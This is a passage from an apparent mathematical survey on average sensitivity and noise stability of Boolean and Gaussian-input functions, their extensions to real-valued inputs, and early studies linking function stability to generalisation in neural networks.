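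Kalai and colleagues (2008) extended such results to data with wrong labels. They replaced the separate coefficient estimates with a regression that chooses the polynomial of degree k with the smallest average absolute error. As Servedio explains, the same concentration bounds then guarantee an error close to that of the best function in the class, even if no function in the class fits the labels exactly. This method takes somewhat longer to run.

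### Majority by both routes

Majority is the clearest case in which noise stability gives the better guarantee. *Spectral Concentration and Learning* (Bun, 2022) derives a cutoff degree of order √n/ε from average sensitivity and one of order 1/ε² from noise sensitivity. The table shows approximate values for ε = 0.05, using majority's own noise sensitivity instead of Peres's bound for all halfspaces.

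| Number of bits | Average sensitivity | Cutoff from average sensitivity | Cutoff from noise stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 25 | 500 | 870 |
| 100,001 | 252 | 5,000 | 870 |
| 10,000,001 | 2,523 | 50,000 | 870 |

Below about 3,000 bits, average sensitivity gives the lower cutoff. Above that, its cutoff keeps growing, while the noise stability cutoff stays the same.

The cause is that majority's weight falls slowly as the degree rises. Klivans and colleagues calculated that for large n the weight at an odd degree d is close to (2/(πd))^(3/2). Multiplying each weight by its degree gives terms that shrink only like 1/√d, and their sum, the average sensitivity, is of order √n. The total weight above degree d is about 0.51/√d, which does not grow with n. It falls to 0.05 at a degree of about 100, so even the cutoff of 870 is more than eight times too high. The degree at which this weight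 falls to ε is still of order 1/ε².

The algorithm can succeed with a much lower k. The degree-1 part of majority is a positive multiple of the sum of the bits, so its sign equals majority, even though about 36% of the weight lies at higher degrees. The weight above degree k is an upper bound on the error, which can be far smaller.

Average sensitivity can also lead to the better cutoff when used less directly. *The Average Sensitivity of an Intersection of Half Spaces* (Kane, 2013) uses a technique of Diakonikolas and others that again divides the coordinates of a random input into m bins. Each bin now has one new bit, which determines whether all the old bits in that bin flip together. This turns f into a function g of only m bits. Flipping one randomly chosen input bit of g is equivalent to applying noise at rate 1/m to the input of f, so NS_δ[f] with δ = 1/m is the average of I[g]/m.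 If f is a halfspace, so is g, and a halfspace on m bits has average sensitivity at most √m. This gives Peres's bound of order √δ. For intersections of k halfspaces, the same argument lowers the cutoff from order k²/ε² to order log(k)/ε².

So the weakness of average sensitivity for majority comes from applying it to all n bits at once. But the indirect argument requires a bound that holds for every function g that the grouping can produce, so a single measured value of I[f] is not enough.

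Harsha, Klivans and Meka (2009), in *Bounding the Sensitivity of Polynomial Threshold Functions*, found the same contrast for signs of degree-d polynomials. Their bound on average sensitivity is of order n^(1-1/(4d+6)), which is close to n even for small d, while their bound on noise sensitivity is of order δ^(1/(4d+6)) and does not depend on n.

### Limits of the guarantee

All these guarantees assume uniformly random inputs, or something close to them. Under other distributions, different parities are generally correlated, and the error no longer splits into estimation error and high-degree weight. Wimmer's *Agnostically learning under permutation invariant distributions* extended the method to distributions in which reordering the bits of an input doesn't change its probability. In *Learning Geometric Concepts via Gaussian Surface Area*, Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio (2008) treated Gaussian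 inputs. No such extension can cover every distribution if certain encryption schemes are secure. Zhao describes a construction by Klivans and Sherstov in which an intersection of many halfspaces decrypts messages. An efficient learner for such intersections could train on messages it had encrypted itself and then decrypt other people's.

The guarantees also cover only one algorithm, coefficient estimation. They show that it finds a good low-degree polynomial, but not that gradient descent on a neural network would find that polynomial or a similar function. Theorists took up that problem later. The step from stability to low-degree weight does apply to any network with outputs ±1. *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (Araya, Datres and Kutyniok, 2025) uses it for networks with random weights, but its theorems do not cover training.

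A function with high-degree weight can still be easy to learn by other methods. The parity of 10 unknown bits out of 100 has all its weight at degree 10, so every coefficient below that degree is zero and the low-degree algorithm learns nothing from them. At degree 10, it has to find one non-zero coefficient among about 17 trillion. Gaussian elimination can identify the parity from about 110 random examples with probability above 99.9%. If we write the bits as 0 and 1, each example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, in 100 unknowns that indicate which bits belong to the parity.

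Gaussian elimination needs exact labels to learn a parity, and it fails if a constant fraction of them are wrong. An algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman still works in that case, but takes time 2^(O(n/log n)). Learners that use only approximate averages over the data have trouble with parity even when every label is correct. By Parseval's identity, a function with values between -1 and 1 can have a correlation of 0.01 or more with at most 10,000 parities. One average, measured to that accuracy, can therefore test at most 10,000 of the 2^n possible answers.

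## Extending both measures to real-valued inputs, 1985 to 2017

Flipping a bit is unambiguous because a bit has only one other value. A real number has infinitely many, so extending average sensitivity to real inputs requires choosing among them. The choice matters for neural networks because most of them compute on real numbers, such as pixel intensities or the embeddings (lists of numbers) that represent words in a language model.

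O'Donnell traces the difficulty to the half-difference D_i f, which compares f at the two settings of a bit. A coordinate with three or more values has no single pair to compare. For bit inputs and ±1 outputs, the half-difference is always -1, 0 or 1, so its average square and average absolute value both equal the probability that it is non-zero. *On the sum of L1 influences* (2013) points out that this is why several definitions of influence agree for such functions. The definitions can differ for real-valued functions. *On The Influences of Variables on Boolean Functions in Product Spaces* (2009) counts at least three definitions in the literature for general product spaces, in which the coordinates are independent but need not be bits.

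### Redrawing one coordinate

The simplest substitute for a flip is to discard the value of one coordinate and draw a new one from the same distribution. O'Donnell defines the influence of coordinate i as the average variance of f when only that coordinate varies:

Inf_i[f] = E[Var_{xᵢ} f(x)]

For outputs ±1, the influence of an input is twice the probability that redrawing it changes the output. A redrawn bit keeps its old value half the time, so the factor of 2 recovers the original definition. In O'Donnell's example, a function takes two symbols, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and returns 1 if both are c and 0 otherwise. The first symbol matters only if the second is c, which has probability 1/3. The output then has variance 2/9, so the first symbol's influence is 1/3 × 2/9 = 2/27.

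Much of the earlier theory still holds. Every such function is a sum of uncorrelated parts, each involving a particular set of coordinates. If W^k is the weight of the parts that involve exactly k coordinates, the influences again sum to Σ k · W^k. The matching noise keeps each coordinate with probability ρ and redraws it otherwise, and the function's stability under this noise is again Σ ρ^k · W^k. Both tail bounds follow as before. Mossel and colleagues proved "Majority Is Stablest" for this kind of noise on any finite product space.

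But k counts coordinates, regardless of how complicated the function is within each one. If f depends on x₁ alone, its total influence is its variance. For a Gaussian input, the sign of x₁ and the sign of sin(100x₁) therefore both score 1, although the second changes more than a hundred times between -2 and 2. A wider family of definitions, the h-influences, has the same weakness. As *Perimeters, uniform enlargement and high dimensions* (2014) explains, they depend on how much of each line parallel to an axis lies inside a set, not on how often the line enters and leaves it.

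Friedgut's junta theorem also fails for redrawing. Consider a function f of n Gaussian inputs, each of which exceeds a level t with probability 1/n. The function is -1 if at least one input exceeds t, and +1 otherwise. Input i matters only if all the others are below t, so the total influence is 4(1-1/n)^n, or about 1.47 for large n. Yet f is not close to a junta. The inputs in any small subset will almost always all lie below t, so the best guess from them is always -1, which is wrong about 37% of the time. The proof for bits relied on noise to make rare events unlikely to persist. Redrawing doesn't do this, because an input above t keeps its value with probability ρ, however rare such values are.

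### From grids to gradients

Another approach is to round each input to one of m levels and compare the outputs at neighbouring levels, which is closer to a small disturbance of a pixel. The result depends on m. Suppose the levels are equally likely and evenly spaced between 0 and 1. For a smooth function f of one input, a step to the next level changes the output by about f'(x)/m, which goes to zero as m grows. To get a useful limit, we have to divide by the step length.

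Squaring the changes before averaging gives the average of f'(x)² in the limit, while taking absolute values gives the average of |f'(x)|. The two measures behave differently when f jumps from -1 to +1 at one point. A step of length 1/m crosses the jump with probability about 1/m and then changes the output by 2. The average squared change is about 4/m, and dividing it by 1/m² gives about 4m, which grows without limit as m increases. The average absolute change is about 2/m, and dividing it by 1/m gives about 2.

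With n inputs, these limits lead to two measures:

- The mean squared gradient is Σ_i E[(∂_i f)²], where ∂_i f is the rate of change of f in coordinate i.
- The total geometric influence is Σ_i E|∂_i f|.

The theorems are also weaker on the grid itself. *An unified approach to the Junta theorem for discrete and continuous models* bounds the number of inputs the junta depends on by an exponential in the inverse of a constant that measures how strongly noise smooths functions on the space. For a ring of m levels with steps between neighbours, this constant is of order 1/m², so the bound is exponential in m².

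### Geometric influence and its junta theorem

*Geometric influences* (Keller, Mossel and Sen, 2009) defined geometric influence for sets. To find the influence of coordinate i on a set A, one fixes the other coordinates at random, which leaves a line, then widens the part of the line inside A by r at each end and divides the added probability by r. The geometric influence is the average of this ratio as r shrinks to zero. If A is monotone, meaning that raising an input can never take a point out of A, each line enters A at most once, and the influence is the average density at the point of entry. For smooth functions, geometric influence corresponds to the average of |∂_i f|, which *An unified approach to the Junta theorem for discrete and continuous models* uses.

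For a monotone set A, the sum of the influences measures the size of the boundary. Replacing every point of A with a cube of side 2r centred on it enlarges A, and the added probability divided by r tends to the sum of the influences as r tends to 0. Keller and colleagues proved this for monotone sets and report that it also holds for convex sets, but not for sets in general.

Their main theorem is a counterpart, for Gaussian inputs, of the theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial. For a set of probability t, some coordinate has geometric influence of at least c · t(1-t) · √(log n)/n, where c is a universal constant. The theorem for bits has log n instead of √(log n). The Gaussian bound is tight up to a constant factor for the function that tests whether any input exceeds a high level. Counting a jump from -1 to +1 as a change of 2, this function's total geometric influence is about 2.5 for 1,000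 inputs and 3.6 for a million, while the redrawing measure stays at 1.47.

Keller and colleagues also proved a junta theorem for monotone sets. If s is the sum of I_i · √(-log I_i) over the geometric influences I_i, the set differs with probability at most ε from a set that depends on at most exp(O(s/ε)) coordinates. The additional logarithmic factor is necessary. Without it, the theorem would imply that the same high-level test is close to a junta on exp(O(√(log n))) coordinates, but no junta on such a vanishing share of the n coordinates approximates the test well.

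Raphaël Bouyrie, in *An unified approach to the Junta theorem for discrete and continuous models* (2017), extended the result from sets to real-valued functions. The inputs must be independent with a density e^(-v), where the second derivative of v is at least some positive constant. Gaussian inputs meet this condition. If the total geometric influence of f stays fixed as the number of coordinates n grows, then f differs by at most ε, in average absolute value, from a function g that depends on a number of coordinates that does not grow with n. Averaging f over the coordinates with little influence gives g. The proof smooths f with noise, then shows that averaging over those coordinates changes the smoothed function little.

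This theorem handles a case where the squared version of influence fails. The normalised sum (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n depends equally on every input, but its mean squared gradient is 1, the same as for x₁ alone. Its total geometric influence is √n, so the theorem correctly does not imply that a small junta approximates it.

Total geometric influence has the drawback of depending on the choice of axes. A rotation leaves the Gaussian input distribution unchanged but can turn x₁ into the normalised sum of all the coordinates. Keller and colleagues showed that, under a mild regularity condition, a random rotation raises the expected total geometric influence of a convex set to at least order √n. Any measure that detects juntas, which are functions of only a few coordinates, must depend on the axes, because a rotation can turn a junta into a function of every coordinate.

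### Gaussian noise and the Hermite expansion

Noise stability needs no substitute for a flip. Let X have n independent standard Gaussian coordinates, let Z be an independent vector of the same kind, and set

Y = ρX + √(1-ρ²) · Z

Each coordinate of Y has variance ρ² + (1-ρ²) = 1, so Y has the same distribution as X, and matching coordinates of X and Y have correlation ρ. Gaussian noise stability is again Stab_ρ[f] = E[f(X) f(Y)]. The noise operator T_ρ f(x) = E[f(ρx + √(1-ρ²) · Z)] averages f over points near ρx. Mathematicians call this family of operators the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck semigroup and usually write ρ = e^(-t), where t is how long the noise has acted.

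To obtain a formula like Σ ρ^k · W^k, we need functions that play the role of parities. The Hermite polynomials do this. The first four are

h₀(z) = 1, h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z²-1)/√2, h₃(z) = (z³-3z)/√6

O'Donnell derives their behaviour under noise from one exponential, whose power series in t defines all of them:

exp(tz - t²/2) = Σ_j (t^j/√(j!)) · h_j(z)

Suppose X and Y are single Gaussians with correlation ρ. Then sX + tY is Gaussian with variance s² + t² + 2ρst, and the average of the exponential of a Gaussian with mean zero is e raised to half its variance. Hence

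E[exp(sX - s²/2) · exp(tY - t²/2)] = exp(ρst) = Σ_j ρ^j · s^j t^j / j!

If we replace both exponentials on the left with their Hermite series, the coefficient of s^j t^k is E[h_j(X) h_k(Y)]/√(j! k!). The right-hand side has only terms with equal powers of s and t, so E[h_j(X) h_k(Y)] is ρ^j if j = k and zero otherwise. Setting ρ = 1 shows that different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated and that each has mean square 1.

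With n inputs, a list α = (α₁, …, αₙ) assigns a degree to each coordinate. The product of the h_{αᵢ}(xᵢ) is a polynomial h_α of total degree |α| = α₁ + … + αₙ. Every f with a finite mean square has a unique Hermite expansion f = Σ_α f̂(α) · h_α. When we multiply the expansions of f(X) and f(Y) and average, only matching terms remain, and each contributes one factor of ρ for every unit of degree:

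Stab_ρ[f] = Σ_α ρ^|α| · f̂(α)²

If W^k now denotes the sum of the squared Hermite coefficients with |α| = k, this formula is the same as the earlier one and implies the same tail bound.

Papers differ in how they scale the polynomials. The versions above suit Gaussians with variance 1, while the "physicists'" versions suit variance ½. Haris and colleagues define the noise for variance 1 but derive the formula with the physicists' polynomials. The formula is correct, but computing coefficients requires polynomials and inputs on the same scale.

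### An exact counterpart of average sensitivity

The derivative of h_j is √j · h_{j-1}. Differentiating the expansion of f in coordinate i therefore multiplies each coefficient by √αᵢ and lowers one degree by 1. The average of (∂_i f)² is then Σ_α αᵢ · f̂(α)², and adding over i gives

Σ_i E[(∂_i f)²] = Σ_α |α| · f̂(α)² = Σ_k k · W^k

The formula for the mean squared gradient has the same form as the formula for average sensitivity. The mean squared gradient is also the slope of Gaussian noise stability at ρ = 1, just as average sensitivity is the slope of noise stability at ρ = 1 on the cube. The weight at degree T and above is at most the mean squared gradient divided by T.

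The mean squared gradient is also the limit of the ordinary average sensitivity of f when random bits simulate its Gaussian inputs. To simulate each input, we add M random ±1 bits and divide by √M, which gives a nearly Gaussian value for large M by the central limit theorem. Flipping one bit moves an input by 2/√M. If f is smooth, half the resulting change in f is about ∂_i f/√M, with square (∂_i f)²/M. The influences of the M bits for input i therefore add up to about E[(∂_i f)²], and summing over all inputs gives the mean squared gradient.

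This also explains why it is infinite for a function with jumps. Under the same substitution, the sign of x₁ becomes the majority of M bits, whose average sensitivity grows like √M.

O'Donnell warns that the mean squared gradient usually differs from the redrawing version of I[f], though he calls it tempting to use that notation for the gradient too. The two agree if no coordinate in f is raised to a power above 1. They differ for h₅(x₁), which counts five times in the mean squared gradient and once under redrawing.

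### A step and a wave

The function sign(x₁) takes different values at X and Y exactly when X₁ and Y₁ have opposite signs. Its Gaussian noise stability is therefore (2/π) · arcsin ρ, by the angle argument already used for majority.

To compute the gradient measures, we replace the jump with a steep ramp of width w. The slope on the ramp is 2/w, and X₁ falls there with probability about 0.4w, because the Gaussian density at zero is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The average absolute slope is therefore about 0.8 for any small w, while the average squared slope is about 1.6/w, which tends to infinity as w shrinks to zero. The limit of the average absolute slope, about 0.8, is the function's total variation weighted by the Gaussian density, and is twice the geometric influence of the set where x₁ is positive.

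For the wave sin(ωx₁), a larger ω means faster oscillation. The product of two sines is half the difference between the cosines of ω(X₁ - Y₁) and ω(X₁ + Y₁). These arguments are Gaussian with variances 2ω²(1-ρ) and 2ω²(1+ρ), and the average cosine of a Gaussian with mean zero and variance v is e^(-v/2). This gives

Stab_ρ = ½(e^(-ω²(1-ρ)) - e^(-ω²(1+ρ)))

Setting ρ = 1 gives the mean square, ½(1 - e^(-2ω²)), which is close to ½ for large ω. The mean squared gradient is ω² times the average of cos²(ωx₁), or ½ω²(1 + e^(-2ω²)). The geometric influence is ω times the average of |cos(ωx₁)|, which is close to 2ω/π for large ω.

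For large ω, the redrawing measure stays near ½, while geometric influence grows like ω and the mean squared gradient grows like ω². Noise stability falls roughly like e^(-ω²(1-ρ)).

| Function of Gaussian inputs | Redrawing | Mean squared gradient | Geometric influence | Stability at ρ = 0.9, divided by mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| (x₁ + … + x₁₀₀)/10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.90 |
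| Sign of x₁ | 1 | infinite | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Sign of x₁ + … + x₁₀₀ | 9.0 | infinite | 8.0 | 0.71 |
| sin(x₁) | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| sin(3x₁) | 0.50 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 0.41 |
| sin(10x₁) | 0.50 | 50 | 6.4 | 0.00005 |

The measures can even rank the same two functions in opposite orders. The mean squared gradient is 50 for sin(10x₁) and infinite for the sign of x₁, so sin(10x₁) is simpler by that measure. Geometric influence and noise stability both rank the sign of x₁ as simpler.

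With Gaussian inputs, the sign of x₁ and the sign of the sum of 100 inputs have the same noise stability at every ρ, because rotating the inputs turns one function into the other and leaves the noise distribution unchanged. On the cube, the corresponding functions, dictator and majority, lose stability at very different rates as ρ falls from 1. This difference helps distinguish a junta, which depends on only a few bits, from a function that depends on every bit, but it disappears with Gaussian inputs.

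### The most stable sets

Borell's 1985 theorem, which the proof of "Majority Is Stablest" relies on, shows that for ρ between 0 and 1, no function with mean zero and values between -1 and 1 has Gaussian noise stability above (2/π) · arcsin ρ. The sign of x₁ reaches this limit, as does any other halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin.

O'Donnell gives a short proof for some values of ρ. Let f have outputs ±1, each with probability ½, and let r(θ) be the probability that f differs at two Gaussian points with correlation ρ = cos θ. If X and Z are independent Gaussian points, the curve (cos φ)X + (sin φ)Z runs from X to Z as φ goes from 0 to π/2, and two points on it separated by an angle θ have correlation cos θ. Since X and Z are independent, f differs between them with probability ½. If we divide the curve into ℓ equal steps and f differs between X and Z, then f must change on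 at least one step. So ½ ≤ ℓ · r(π/(2ℓ)), which means r(θ) is at least θ/π when θ = π/(2ℓ). A halfspace through the origin attains this bound, because its r(θ) is exactly θ/π.

The same argument, using small steps, also bounds r(θ) in terms of the size of a set's boundary. For a set with a regular boundary, the Gaussian surface area is the Gaussian probability of a thin band around the boundary, divided by the band's width. The bound is r(θ) ≤ √(2/π) · θ · (surface area). *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026) credits a bound of this kind to Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio (2008), who used it to learn sets with small surface area.

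Many sets have a small Gaussian surface area whatever the dimension. The surface area is about 0.4 for a halfspace through the origin and at most of order √(log k) for an intersection of k halfspaces. Kane (2009) proved in *The Gaussian Surface Area and Noise Sensitivity of Degree-d Polynomials* that it is at most d/√(2π) for the set where a degree-d polynomial is positive. The noise sensitivity of such a set is at most about d√(2δ)/π for small δ = 1-ρ.

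Surface area uses the Euclidean length of the gradient, while geometric influence adds up the absolute values of its components, so the surface area of a set is never larger than its total geometric influence. Low geometric influence therefore also limits the weight above degree T, but only at a rate of order 1/√T. The 1/T bound that holds for the mean squared gradient fails for geometric influence, as the sign of x₁ shows. This function has the same weights as majority in the limit of many bits, so about 0.05 of its weight lies above degree 100, while its geometric influence divided by 100 is only 0.008.

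### Does average sensitivity lack a natural extension?

The mean squared gradient is an exact counterpart of average sensitivity for smooth functions of Gaussian inputs, so Haris and colleagues' claim that average sensitivity "lacks a natural generalization to real-valued domains" is too strong. The mean squared gradient is infinite for a classifier that returns only a label, but most networks first compute continuous scores, whose gradient is usually finite, and then pick the label with the highest score.

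Haris and colleagues also object that sensitivity on finite grids is cumbersome to define and impractical to estimate by sampling. The redrawing version avoids most of these problems. To estimate the total influence, we redraw one randomly chosen coordinate, square the change in the output, average over many trials, and multiply by n/2. The estimate is unbiased, and each trial needs only two evaluations of f. Later studies of transformers use related measures, based on altering one word or image patch at a time.

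Average sensitivity has several extensions to real-valued inputs that give different results, and none keeps every property of the original. Redrawing a coordinate keeps the sum over coordinates, but Friedgut's theorem no longer holds, and the measure does not detect oscillation within a coordinate. The mean squared gradient keeps the sum over degrees but is infinite for functions with jumps and cannot detect juntas. Geometric influence has a junta theorem but no formula in terms of the weights W^k, since x₁ and the normalised sum have identical weights but different geometric influences. Haris and colleagues recommend geometric influence as a more robust alternative and measure it in language models.

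Noise stability also has more than one extension. Keeping each coordinate with probability ρ and otherwise redrawing it is equivalent to applying correlated noise when the inputs are bits, but not when they are Gaussian. At ρ = 0.9, the noise stability of sin(10x₁) is 90% of its mean square with redrawing noise, but only 0.005% with Gaussian noise.

One drawback of the Gaussian version is that we need to know roughly how fast a function oscillates before we can choose a suitable ρ. At ρ = 0.9, sin(10x₁) and sin(20x₁) both have stability so close to zero that we could not distinguish them using estimates from a few thousand samples, although their mean squared gradients differ by a factor of four. Separating them by stability requires 1-ρ of order 1/ω², where ω is the frequency.

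The other drawback is the assumption that inputs are Gaussian with independent coordinates, which a language model's input embeddings do not satisfy. Each word or word fragment has one fixed vector, so each position has a finite list of possible inputs, and adding Gaussian noise almost always produces a vector that is not on the list. If X is not Gaussian, Y generally has a different distribution from X, and the Hermite formula no longer holds. Measuring stability on artificial Gaussian inputs restores the formula, but the result then describes the network's behaviour on inputs it never receives in use.

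Gradients are more flexible here because we can average them over real data, whatever its distribution. However, the theorems do not automatically carry over to every distribution. Keller and colleagues list dependent coordinates as the most challenging extension of their work, and write that even the natural definition of influence is unclear in that case.

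## First links to generalisation in neural networks, 2018 to 2025

The first large experiments on sensitivity and generalisation used gradients averaged over real images. Other researchers studied networks with random weights, noise inside trained networks, and targets that gradient descent cannot learn. Their results bear on three different claims:

- The target, meaning the function that produced the labels, is stable.
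- The function that the network has learned is stable.
- The network generalises because its function is stable.

A network's function can be stable without generalising. For example, a constant function is perfectly stable, but it is wrong on half of all inputs if the target is a parity. The experiments from before 2025 are also dated. Most used small images or short strings of bits, and many used only fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer.

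### Gradients and the generalisation gap

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured the input-output Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class probability with respect to every pixel. They averaged the Jacobian norm, the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives, over test images. If Gaussian noise of small variance v is added to each pixel, the squared change in the output is on average about v times the squared norm. The squared norm is therefore a local version of the mean squared gradient, summed over the classes.

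The study covered 335,671 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The networks had 2 to 65 layers and up to 65,536 units per layer, and each was trained with one of five optimisers on either true or random labels. The main comparison on CIFAR-10 used only the 2,160 networks that classified every training image correctly, so differences in the generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy) came only from test accuracy. Networks with a smaller Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller gap, and the same held on the other three image datasets.

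Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting. The generalisation gap and the Jacobian norm were both larger when networks were trained on random labels, without shifted and mirrored copies of the images, or with each weight update computed from the whole training set instead of a small batch.

These are correlations, and the random labels show why they cannot establish the cause. Shuffling the labels makes the target itself unstable, because similar images now have unrelated labels. A network that fits them has to change its output rapidly between training images, and no network, however smooth, can predict random labels on new ones. Shuffling therefore increases both the norm and the gap.

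The Jacobian norm also partly measures confidence. Networks convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which flattens out when one class has nearly all the probability. In Novak and colleagues' approximation, the gradient of the correct class's probability p is roughly proportional to p(1-p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A network can therefore cut this gradient 25-fold by becoming more confident, without changing any of its answers. Confidence probably accounts for part of the correlation, since the norm computed from the raw scores predicted test performance less well. It also explains why some images that the network misclassified with high confidence had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

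*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the comparison to convolutional networks, then the standard design for images. It reports that sensitivity, even when measured before training, predicts the test loss.

### Functions from random weights

If sensitivity before training matters, part of the bias toward stable functions may come from the architecture. A direct test is to draw the weights at random and record the function the network computes.

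In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis drew up to 10 billion sets of weights for a network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 units. Some functions came up again and again, and a curve fitted to the frequencies gives the most common one a probability of about 1%. If all 2^128 Boolean functions of seven bits were equally likely, even one repeat in 10 billion draws would be almost impossible.

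The frequent functions were all simple by several measures. One measure is the probability that flipping one random input bit changes the output plus the probability that flipping two does. The first probability is the average sensitivity divided by n, the number of input bits.

Valle Pérez and colleagues then trained the network on targets of varying complexity. Test error rose with the target's complexity, even among targets that return 0 and 1 equally often. On completely random targets, the network did no better than guessing. These results are evidence that networks of this kind learn simple targets more accurately than complex ones.

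Part of the bias is towards nearly constant functions. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved this for the perceptron, which returns 1 if a weighted sum of its n input bits, each 0 or 1, is positive and 0 otherwise. If the distribution of the weights is symmetric, the number t of possible inputs on which the perceptron returns 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2^n - 1, each with probability 2^(-n). This is because, for any given sizes of the weights, the 2^n patterns of signs are equally likely and each gives a different t.

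Only one function has t = 0, the one that returns 0 on every input, so with seven bits it has probability 1/128, compared with 2^(-128) if all functions were equally likely. A function that returns 1 on a share s of inputs has average sensitivity at most 2sn, so a nearly constant function always has low average sensitivity. But the result of Mingard and colleagues depends on how the bits are encoded. With ±1 inputs, flipping every bit changes the sign of the weighted sum, so the same perceptron gives each answer on exactly half of the inputs.

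De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, studied very wide networks with several layers, ±1 inputs and random Gaussian weights. The networks used ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged. The nearest input with a different classification is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bit flips away from a given n-bit input. The number of random flips needed to change the classification grows in proportion to n, and was about n/3 in simulations. For 1,000 bits, the nearest such input is therefore at least about 5 flips away on average, and changing the classification takes about 330 random flips. For a function drawn uniformly from all Boolean functions, the corresponding numbers are 1 and 2.

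The same theory bounds average sensitivity. Flipping one of the n input bits gives a new score whose correlation with the old one is at least about 1 - 2/n. By the angle argument used for majority, the sign of the score then changes with probability at most about 2/(π√n). Summing over the n bits gives an expected average sensitivity of at most about 0.64√n. For 1,000 bits, the bound is about 20, compared with an average sensitivity of 500 for a uniformly random function.

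A very short program can compute the parity of n bits, but De Palma and colleagues show that the probability of a random network computing it is exponentially small in n. Random networks are therefore biased towards stable functions specifically, and many functions with short descriptions are not stable.

None of these theorems covers training. Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that gradient descent chooses among the functions that fit the data roughly as random sampling would. Even if it does, a bias towards stable functions helps only when the target function is also stable, and it hurts when the target is parity.

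### Noise inside the network

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, used "noise stability" in a different sense, to describe how noise injected at one layer of a network fades in the layers above. They injected Gaussian noise at one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The noise began at 10% of the size of the layer's input, and its relative size fell rapidly as it passed through the higher layers.

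For one layer with weight matrix M and input x, their measure is the average squared error in the output divided by the squared length of the output. If each coordinate of the noise is Gaussian with the same standard deviation as the length of x, this equals

‖M‖_F² · ‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖²

where ‖M‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of M. Suppose x has 1,000 coordinates, so that the noise has 1,000 times the squared length of x. A rotation preserves both lengths and scores 1,000. A matrix that responds only to the direction of x passes the whole signal but a thousandth of the noise, and scores 1.

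Damping of this kind makes a network compressible:

1. Before seeing the training data, fix k random matrices with entries ±1.
2. Multiply each random matrix by its inner product with the layer's weight matrix, and replace the weight matrix with the average of the results. Only the k inner products need storing.
3. The replacement causes an error that behaves like Gaussian noise. If the layers above damp such noise, a small k leaves the outputs on the training images almost unchanged.

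If the compressed network has q stored numbers with r possible values each, there are r^q such networks. For any one of them, the chance that its error on m training images understates its true error by more than u is at most e^(-2mu²). The chance that this happens for at least one of the r^q networks is at most r^q times as large, which is small once u exceeds about √(q ln r / (2m)). So, with high probability, the true error of the compressed network is at most a term of this order plus the share of training images that the original network misclassifies or gets right only narrowly.

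One upper layer of VGG-19 had about 23,000 effective parameters, compared with 2.4 million weights. A lower layer had 3.5 million effective parameters, more than its 0.6 million weights. The seven layers that Arora and colleagues list have about 4.2 million effective parameters in total, and the network was trained on 50,000 images. Ignoring constants, the bound on the error rate is √(q/m), where q is the number of effective parameters and m is the number of training images, which gives about 9. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing, although earlier bounds were larger by many orders of magnitude.

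Comparing two copies of another classifier, AlexNet, is more informative. Both fitted their training labels perfectly, but the copy trained on true labels damped noise better than the copy trained on shuffled labels. Their validation accuracies were 77% and 10% respectively. The theorem covers only the compressed network. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues extended it to the original network in *Compression Implies Generalization* (2021).

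Of the results from 2018, Arora and colleagues' comes closest to proving that stability leads to generalisation, but it uses a different kind of stability from Stab_ρ. They add noise to inner layers and measure its effect on training images, whereas Stab_ρ adds noise to the input and averages over all inputs. Stab_ρ also depends only on the function, while their measure depends on how the network computes it. For example, adding two identical hidden units with outgoing weights +c and -c leaves the function and its Stab_ρ unchanged, because the units' contributions cancel. But noise that hits only one of the units reaches the next layer multiplied by +c or -c, and c can be as large as we like.

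### Targets too unstable for gradient descent

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, used Stab_ρ itself, and applied it to the target. They proved that gradient descent fails if the target is unstable enough. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The target f has outputs ±1, each on half of the inputs, and the inputs are uniformly random both in training and in testing.
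- The input contains n further bits that do not affect the label.
- The network is fully connected, and its random starting weights treat all input positions alike.
- Each step limits the size of the gradients, adds Gaussian noise to them and uses a very large batch of examples.

For every ρ between ½ and 1, the probability of a wrong answer is then at least

½ - C · Stab_ρ[f]^(1/4)

Here C is the product of the number of steps, the learning rate, the gradient limit and the square root of the number of connections, divided by the standard deviation of the added noise.

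The proof uses the symmetry of the starting weights, which favour no input position. Learning f is therefore as hard as learning a copy of f with its 2n input positions shuffled at random. The shuffle moves a product of k relevant bits entirely onto relevant positions with probability at most 2^(-k), so the average squared correlation between f and a shuffled copy is at most Σ 2^(-k) · W^k, which is Stab_ρ[f] at ρ = ½. If this is tiny, the gradients for nearly all the shuffled targets are nearly the same, and the added noise hides the remaining difference.

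Abbe and colleagues wanted to explain results on "pointer value retrieval", a benchmark in which the first few bits of the input select a window of later bits and the label is a fixed function of that window. In their smallest example, f returns x₂x₃ if x₁ = 1 and x₃x₄ if x₁ = -1:

f = ½x₂x₃ + ½x₃x₄ + ½x₁x₂x₃ - ½x₁x₃x₄

Half the weight is at degree 2 and half at degree 3, so I[f] = 2.5 and Stab_ρ[f] = ½ρ² + ½ρ³. At ρ = ½ the stability is 0.19 and its fourth root is 0.66, so the theorem is informative only if C is below about 0.76.

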